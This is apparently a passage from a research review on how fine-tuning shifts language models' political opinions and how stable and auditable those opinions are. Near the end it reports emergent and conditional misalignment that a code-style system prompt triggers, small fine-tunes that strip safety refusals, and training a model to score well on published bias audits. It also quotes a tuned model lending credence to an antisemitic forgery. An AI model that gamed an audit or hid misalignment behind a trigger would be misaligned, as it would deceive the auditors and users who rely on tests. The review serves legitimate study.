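When two runs train a model on answers from opposite political sides, their results can be split into a part that depends on the side and a part that both runs share. In Graham and colleagues' economics experiment, the shifts on other topics were 0.19 to the right and 0.17 to the left. The part that depends on the side is half the distance between the two results, or 0.18. The shared part is their midpoint, 0.01 to the right. General incoherence should show up mainly in the shared part, as it probably did in Terry's sports experiment. The method works less well for a model that starts near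 one end of the scale.

Even when the two copies shift in opposite directions, two of the four explanations remain possible. Left-leaning and right-leaning answers usually differ in both vocabulary and position, so a change of tone would also produce opposite shifts. And if the original model usually declined to answer, each copy may have gained a position that the original didn't have. A shift can also be largely confined to the test format, as in Weeber and colleagues' right-trained models, which mostly still wrote left-leaning texts.

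Graham and colleagues' forced-choice test, which used no model judge, showed the same pattern, so the pattern can't be explained by a judge mistaking tone for position. This is good evidence that the position changed, but forced choice has the problems that Röttger and colleagues identified. It hides when a model would decline to answer, and the chosen option may not match what the model would write. The case for a real change is stronger when open and forced answers agree, as these mostly did.

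Agreement from a second judge is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues' second judge confirmed the direction of most shifts, but two language models may have learned the same associations between style and politics from similar training text. If both classify dry economic prose as conservative, they will agree and both be wrong. *PoliticsBench* uses agreement between judges as a sign of how clearly an answer expresses political values, but an answer can express them clearly through vocabulary alone.

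A bigger risk arises when the same model family writes the training answers and grades the results, as GPT-4 did for Chen and colleagues. The lean score may then partly measure how well the retrained model imitates GPT-4's portrayal of a conservative. Graham and colleagues' main tests carry a similar risk, because GPT-4.1 may share some tendencies with the retrained copies it graded.

One remedy is to give the judge an easier task. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 decide only whether an answer agreed or disagreed with a given statement, and its labels matched those of human annotators in at least 99 per cent of 200 cases. The answers were skewed towards disagreement, which made the task easier, but the result is still much better than the agreement Chen and colleagues found when GPT-4 labelled answers left, right or neutral. If the experimenter decides in advance which side each statement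 favours, the judge never has to assess ideology. Wachter and colleagues used a judge in the same way. However, this method misses any slant in how the model argues.

Human readers can check for that slant if they don't know which model wrote each answer. In Wachter and colleagues' study, the researchers rated the political lean of a sample of answers themselves, and they knew what to expect from each model.

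### What a convincing experiment needs

No single test can separate all four kinds of change, so an experimenter needs several controls together:

- A control fine-tune on neutral or balanced answers, with the same format, length and tone as the partisan ones and the same number of updates. If the neutral answers are a different kind of text, like Kamal and colleagues' film reviews, any difference in the results could come from the format.
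- Training in both directions, with left-leaning and right-leaning answers to the same questions. Several training runs for each side would show how much the result varies by chance.
- Several wordings of every test question, with the same set before and after training. The shift should be clearly larger than the differences between wordings, and it should point the same way in nearly all of them.
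- Both open and closed answers, with a separate count of how often the model declines. Scoring a refusal as neutral, or leaving it out, can create a shift or hide one.
- A coherence check on the political answers themselves. A model that agrees both that the rich pay too much tax and that they pay too little has no position on the subject.

Reversed statements are an easy way to do the last check, and they also catch a model that agrees with everything. Debevc and colleagues warn that such a model can score far from the centre, because the Political Compass Test treats agreement itself as political. Jochen Hartmann and colleagues tried reversed statements on GPT-3.5 in 2023. According to Röttger and colleagues' review, the model stayed in the same quadrant but looked much more centrist than on the original test, so part of its original score probably came from how the statements were phrased.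 A test of general ability can't replace this check, because a model that contradicts itself about taxes could still solve mathematics problems.

Graham and colleagues' economics experiment comes closest to meeting these requirements. It has a balanced control in the same academic style, training in both directions, and both open and forced answers. Its main gap is that it doesn't repeat the training runs.

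## What cheap shifts imply for the stability of a trained opinion profile

If a hundred examples can move a model's political answers, it is tempting to conclude that those answers were never firmly in place. The argument runs as follows:

- Small one-sided training sets move a model's opinion profile.
- The movement is real, and it reaches topics outside the training set.
- Anything so cheap to overwrite is not stable.
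- Therefore, no opinion profile that comes from post-training is stable.

Strong evidence shows that supervised fine-tuning on a small set of answers that all take the same side can shift a model's political opinions, but this evidence doesn't cover every training method. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 9,453 openly one-sided preference examples, and one common algorithm left its stance on immigration almost unchanged.

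In the best-controlled experiments, such as Graham and colleagues' work on economics answers, the change in opinions is real and broad. That claim is weaker for shifts that mostly stay within the test format, such as the rightward shift in Weeber and colleagues' experiment.

A trained opinion profile can be easy to overwrite and still persist when no one is trying to change it. Its stability depends on whether the model goes through ordinary use, fine-tuning on unrelated material, later training by its developer, or deliberate political retraining, and the evidence differs for each.

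### Ordinary use

A conversation doesn't alter a model's weights, so the same prompt has the same spread of possible answers in the thousandth conversation as in the first. Its opinion profile can't change until someone retrains or replaces the model.

The prompts do vary, and this changes the answers. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, prompts that described a right-authoritarian persona moved every tested model in the intended direction. Left-libertarian personas moved all the models towards the libertarian end, but some of the smaller ones did not move left on economics. An exploratory test of GPT-5.1 gave a similar pattern. The weights stayed the same, so each model could already give several sets of political answers, depending on the prompt. A profile measured with bare questions describes how the model answers when it has no information about the user.

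A model might also lose its retrained opinions during an argument. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates coalition talks between political parties, trains its models in two stages for this reason. It argues that supervised fine-tuning only adds a partisan style on top of the model's habit of encyclopedic neutrality, and that the habit returns under hostile questioning. It therefore adds a second stage, DPO, with neutral or opposing answers as the rejected ones. If this account is right, a model could answer a questionnaire like a committed partisan but abandon its position after a few challenges. Most experiments on ideological fine-tuning ask each question only once, so they would miss this.

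### Unrelated fine-tuning

Companies fine-tune models for non-political purposes, such as summarising documents or answering customers. A trained opinion profile would be of little use if the next round of such fine-tuning erased it.

Fine-tuning on neutral data changed the political scores in most of Kamal and colleagues' comparisons, even though parameter-efficient methods update few of a model's weights. Unrelated fine-tuning can therefore shift the exact position of a model's opinion profile.

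The study mainly counted how often the scores moved, so it is less clear whether such training changes which side a model takes. Anyone who tunes a model for another purpose has good reason to retest its politics, but can't reliably predict from the evidence which way they will have moved.

### Later training by the developer

Bhatia and colleagues followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights through the usual stages of post-training. At intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. They reported drift, the change in each stance's average probability, so a drift of +0.15 is a rise of 15 percentage points.

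Supervised training set the stances early. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the smallest Llama's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, and the share was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supporting share by 0.15. These shifts matched the data, in which GPT-4o labelled 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67 per cent of the relevant Alpaca examples supportive. Both collections were meant to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also shifted the models' opinions. But these runs started from base models, so they show how fast a profile forms, not how easily later training replaces one.

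The researchers next applied preference training, using UltraFeedback, a general dataset in which the chosen and rejected answers differ mostly in style. They compared PPO (the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback), DPO and SimPO. SimPO omits DPO's comparison with the starting model, and its training signal weakens once the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by a set margin. The table shows how far the supporting share drifted.

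| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call this drift minimal. That is fair for DPO's effect on support, but a rise of 0.27 is more than a quarter of all answers. The neutral share also fell in all nine cases, by 0.05 to 0.24. General preference data with little political contrast still made the model take sides more often.

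To find out whether the data or the algorithms had limited the drift, the researchers built the one-sided set, in which each prompt has one answer that supports a position and one that opposes it. On immigration, PPO still moved the smallest Llama's support by no more than 0.02, whichever side they rewarded. DPO raised support by 0.53 when the supportive answers were chosen. With the labels swapped, DPO moved the model towards opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance. SimPO raised support by 0.15.

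So an existing stance can resist training, at least under some algorithms. But part of that resistance comes from an adjustable setting. PPO penalises the model for departing from its starting point, and the stances moved further when the researchers weakened this penalty. A developer who wanted to change the profile could do the same.

Developers also replace their models entirely, yet the leftward lean has persisted. ChatGPT scored left of centre in early 2023, and so did all six chat models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested in 2026. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three models before and after instruction tuning and placed them on the same scale as respondents to the CES, a large survey of American voters. All three moved sharply left and ended up close together, at about −2.75 on the 2022 survey, where strong Democrats averaged −3.06. Since successive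 models don't keep the same weights, developers probably recreate this position each time because they use similar data and similar ideas of what a good answer looks like.

### Deliberate retraining and the way back

A trained opinion profile has little protection against someone who sets out to change it. Graham and colleagues needed only 50 to 200 fine-tuning examples to shift GPT-4.1's opinions on subjects the examples didn't cover.

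Very few people can change a closed model's opinions by fine-tuning, because retraining requires the weights or a tuning service, and an ordinary ChatGPT user has neither. Access is narrowing as OpenAI winds down its fine-tuning service. But anyone can download an open model, retrain it and publish it under a new name.

A shifted model may also be just as easy to shift back. If the shift was made with LoRA, the original weight matrix W is unchanged, so deleting the correction BA restores the original model exactly. Only someone who receives the two already merged has to retrain. If fine-tuning selects a voice the model already has, a hundred left-leaning examples should undo a hundred equally strong right-leaning ones.

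Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a political fine-tune. The closest evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 small updates, using about 2 per cent as many examples, only 0.1 per cent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

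The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 updates, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. By analogy, balanced answers about health might restore a politically shifted model's views on prisons but leave its views on economics slanted.

A quick recovery can also look more durable than it is. The model in *An Emergent Mirage* recovered within 40 safe examples and then seemed immune to a second round of training on risky financial advice, but that immunity disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths of the answers.

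Traces of earlier training can remain even after long training meant to undo it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After this, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure-code training, the rate was about ten times higher. That rate was still only 0.41 per cent, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

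A political version of these experiments would take little compute. An experimenter could shift a model with 1,000 right-leaning economics answers, then train it back with increasing numbers of balanced or left-leaning ones. If the lean score went from −0.6 to +0.5 and then back to −0.5, 0.1 points, or 9 per cent, of the original 1.1-point shift would remain. Some test questions should imitate the style of the economics answers, where a remnant is most likely to appear. The experimenter should also give the same return training to a copy that was never shifted, to show what that training does on its own.

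### Whether models spring back towards their pretraining

A more general theory holds that post-training is fragile because pretraining is so much larger. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to two springs joined end to end, a stiff one for the pretraining data and a soft one for the post-training data. The same force stretches the soft spring further. In their version,

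F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ

where |Dᵢ| is the size of a dataset and ΔKLᵢ is how much further the model's output has moved from that dataset. F is the same for both datasets, so the larger one loses less. OLMo 3's pretraining data is about 1,000 times the size of its post-training data. If the formula held exactly, further fine-tuning would move the model about 1,000 times as far from its post-training data as from its pretraining data.

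The theory predicts that models resist moving away from their pretraining (resistance) and that heavily post-trained models return to it faster (rebound). To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model at successive points in supervised training. They trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. The first direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were below 0.001. The two directions use different target texts, so the loss may have been lower only because earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

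The rebound experiment is more persuasive because it measured behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and a small Gemma model on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on more positive reviews were more positive at first, but they turned negative faster and ended up more negative. Training on safe and then unsafe conversations gave the same pattern. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

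Nobody has tested whether a model's political opinions rebound towards those of its base model. If they did, a developer who trained harder for neutrality would get a model that lost its neutrality sooner. But rebound can't explain most of the political shifts. OLMo 3's base model leans the same way as the finished model, only less, so rebound would weaken a left-of-centre profile without moving it to the right. GPT-3.5 did move to the right after right-leaning training, and the new data must have caused that shift.

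### The comparison with safety training

A small fine-tune can undo other products of post-training besides political opinions. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning compromises the safety training of chat models even when users don't intend it to. Later work, summarised by Graham and colleagues, found some loss of safety after fine-tuning on virtually any dataset. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the spring theory and attributes much of the damage to examples that the safety-trained model predicts badly. The order of training also seems to matter in a similar way. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, supervised training set the stances, and they point to a 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues that traces the safety properties of Google's Gemini to the same stage.

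Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can change a model's political profile, but it can also remove a model's refusal to help with weapons. This is a serious objection to treating political profiles as a special case. If the profile is unstable for this reason, so is the refusal, even though the refusal holds up most of the time for most users of a closed model. "Unstable" would then mean only that someone who controls the weights can change the behaviour, which is true of nearly everything a model does.

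Losing safety training and shifting political opinions still differ in two ways. Graham and colleagues note that researchers mostly explain the loss of safety as forgetting, where fine-tuning weakens the model's habit of refusing. The same fine-tuning procedure, however, can move a model's politics either left or right. Safety training also seems to hold up better against prompts. When Graham and colleagues put insecure-code examples in GPT-4.1's prompt, they did not get the broad misalignment that fine-tuning on such code produces, but left-leaning economics answers in the prompt did move its opinions on other subjects.

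The bigger difference is that training data that shifts political opinions is harder to detect. A company that runs a tuning service can screen for malware or weapons instructions because it knows roughly what they look like. One-sided economics answers are legal and defensible, and a customer may have a good reason to train on them. So although political opinions aren't uniquely fragile, the screening used for safety doesn't transfer easily to them.

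### A thin preference or a real default

The same facts support two descriptions of post-training, which lead to different predictions. Post-training may add a shallow preference among many viewpoints that the model can still express, or it may set a real default that holds until someone retrains the model.

| Test | If the profile is a thin preference | If it is a real default |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan examples in the prompt | The model changes sides on every subject | It changes on the subject shown and much less elsewhere |
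| Training with and against the current lean | Equally easy, once room to move is taken into account | Harder against the lean |
| Later training with little political content | Positions scatter | The lean stays |
| Light training after a deliberate shift | The model goes wherever the new examples point | It returns more easily than it left |

The prompting results suggest that the trained opinion profile is a default, since right-leaning economics examples in the prompt shifted GPT-4.1's opinions on economics and almost nothing else. DPO also had difficulty turning a model against its existing stance on immigration, which fits a default too. The GPT-3.5 results fit a thin preference better, because training on gun questions moved the model about three quarters of the available distance in either direction. The evidence from later training is mixed, and the return test hasn't been run on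 political opinions.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would". The base model called the policy a disaster, whereas the chat model described it neutrally. Tam also scored both models' internal activity along the partisan direction she had found in *The Amplifying Mirror*. The scores spanned a range of 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the chat model.

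Tam then looked at five narrower features that respond to partisan content, including attacks on Joe Biden and progressive advocacy. These features were sometimes active in the base model but never in the chat model. When she artificially activated two of them, the base model's text became partisan, but the chat model's stayed balanced. She concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output, and that the neutrality is "at once, both real and fragile".

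Tam's experiment is good evidence that the chat model has a default which survives some interference, but the disconnection may not be as complete as she suggests. She writes that the internal scores move identically in both models under steering, but this follows from adding a fixed vector, so it isn't a separate finding. The two features also moved the score only about an eighth as far as the full partisan direction did. Her earlier work had changed the same chat model's text by pushing along that full direction, so a stronger push might have changed the text here too. The result also comes from only one chat model, which was trained with DPO and no reinforcement learning.

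Tam also suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from tests that force a choice, since her chat model gave balanced answers when allowed to. That may be true of Llama 3.1 8B, but it doesn't fit the results of *PoliticsBench*, where most models leaned left in open-ended role-play.

A model's default opinions can be real but easy to change: they can decide its answer to nearly every plain question, and an hour of training can still shift them. The evidence fits this combination better than either description alone. The original argument is therefore right about deliberate retraining, partly right about unrelated fine-tuning, and wrong about ordinary use. It may or may not hold for the developer's own later training.

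### Audits and neutrality rules

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest American developers, have both published tests of political bias. OpenAI's is *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) cites. Anthropic's, also from 2025, uses a method called Paired Prompts and covers 60 broad categories and nine types of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

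A good result on such a test applies only to the model tested, not to versions that other people fine-tune from it, even for harmless purposes. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on 62 right-leaning answers to business and finance questions. When they asked it about the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, it replied that the Protocols "hit a nerve". A company could not have predicted this from a clean audit of the original GPT-4.1.

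Developers can also train a model to score well on a published test. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains Llama 3.1 8B on 3,240 new prompt pairs covering Anthropic's categories and task types. One of its methods labels each training answer by its editorial slant, in the hope that the label "UNBIASED" will later produce more even-handed answers. The aim is to make models fairer, but a developer could use the same material just to raise a score. If a model's balance depends on a label in its prompt, an audit has to use the prompt that real users will get.

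Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of standard questions, but the rate was 22.3 per cent with a code-style system prompt. Politically slanted data might likewise shift a model's answers mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, though nobody has checked. An auditor of a workplace assistant should therefore phrase some political questions as workplace questions, as well as using a standard questionnaire.

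*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no system can fully achieve it but that approximations are worth pursuing. A workable rule requiring neutrality therefore has to specify which approximation counts and how to measure it before anyone can judge whether a model's neutrality is stable.

A requirement of ideological neutrality also has to specify which model it covers. A government that makes neutrality a condition of purchase may receive a tuned version of a well-known model, with the supplier's own system prompt. The developer's test results would not cover the tuning or the prompt. The requirement would mean more if it applied to the delivered system and called for a new test after any further training, including training with no political content. Putting several thousand questions to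 a model costs about as much as a small fine-tune. For open models, the buyer can compare checksums (short codes computed from the files) to confirm that the weights in use are the ones that were tested.
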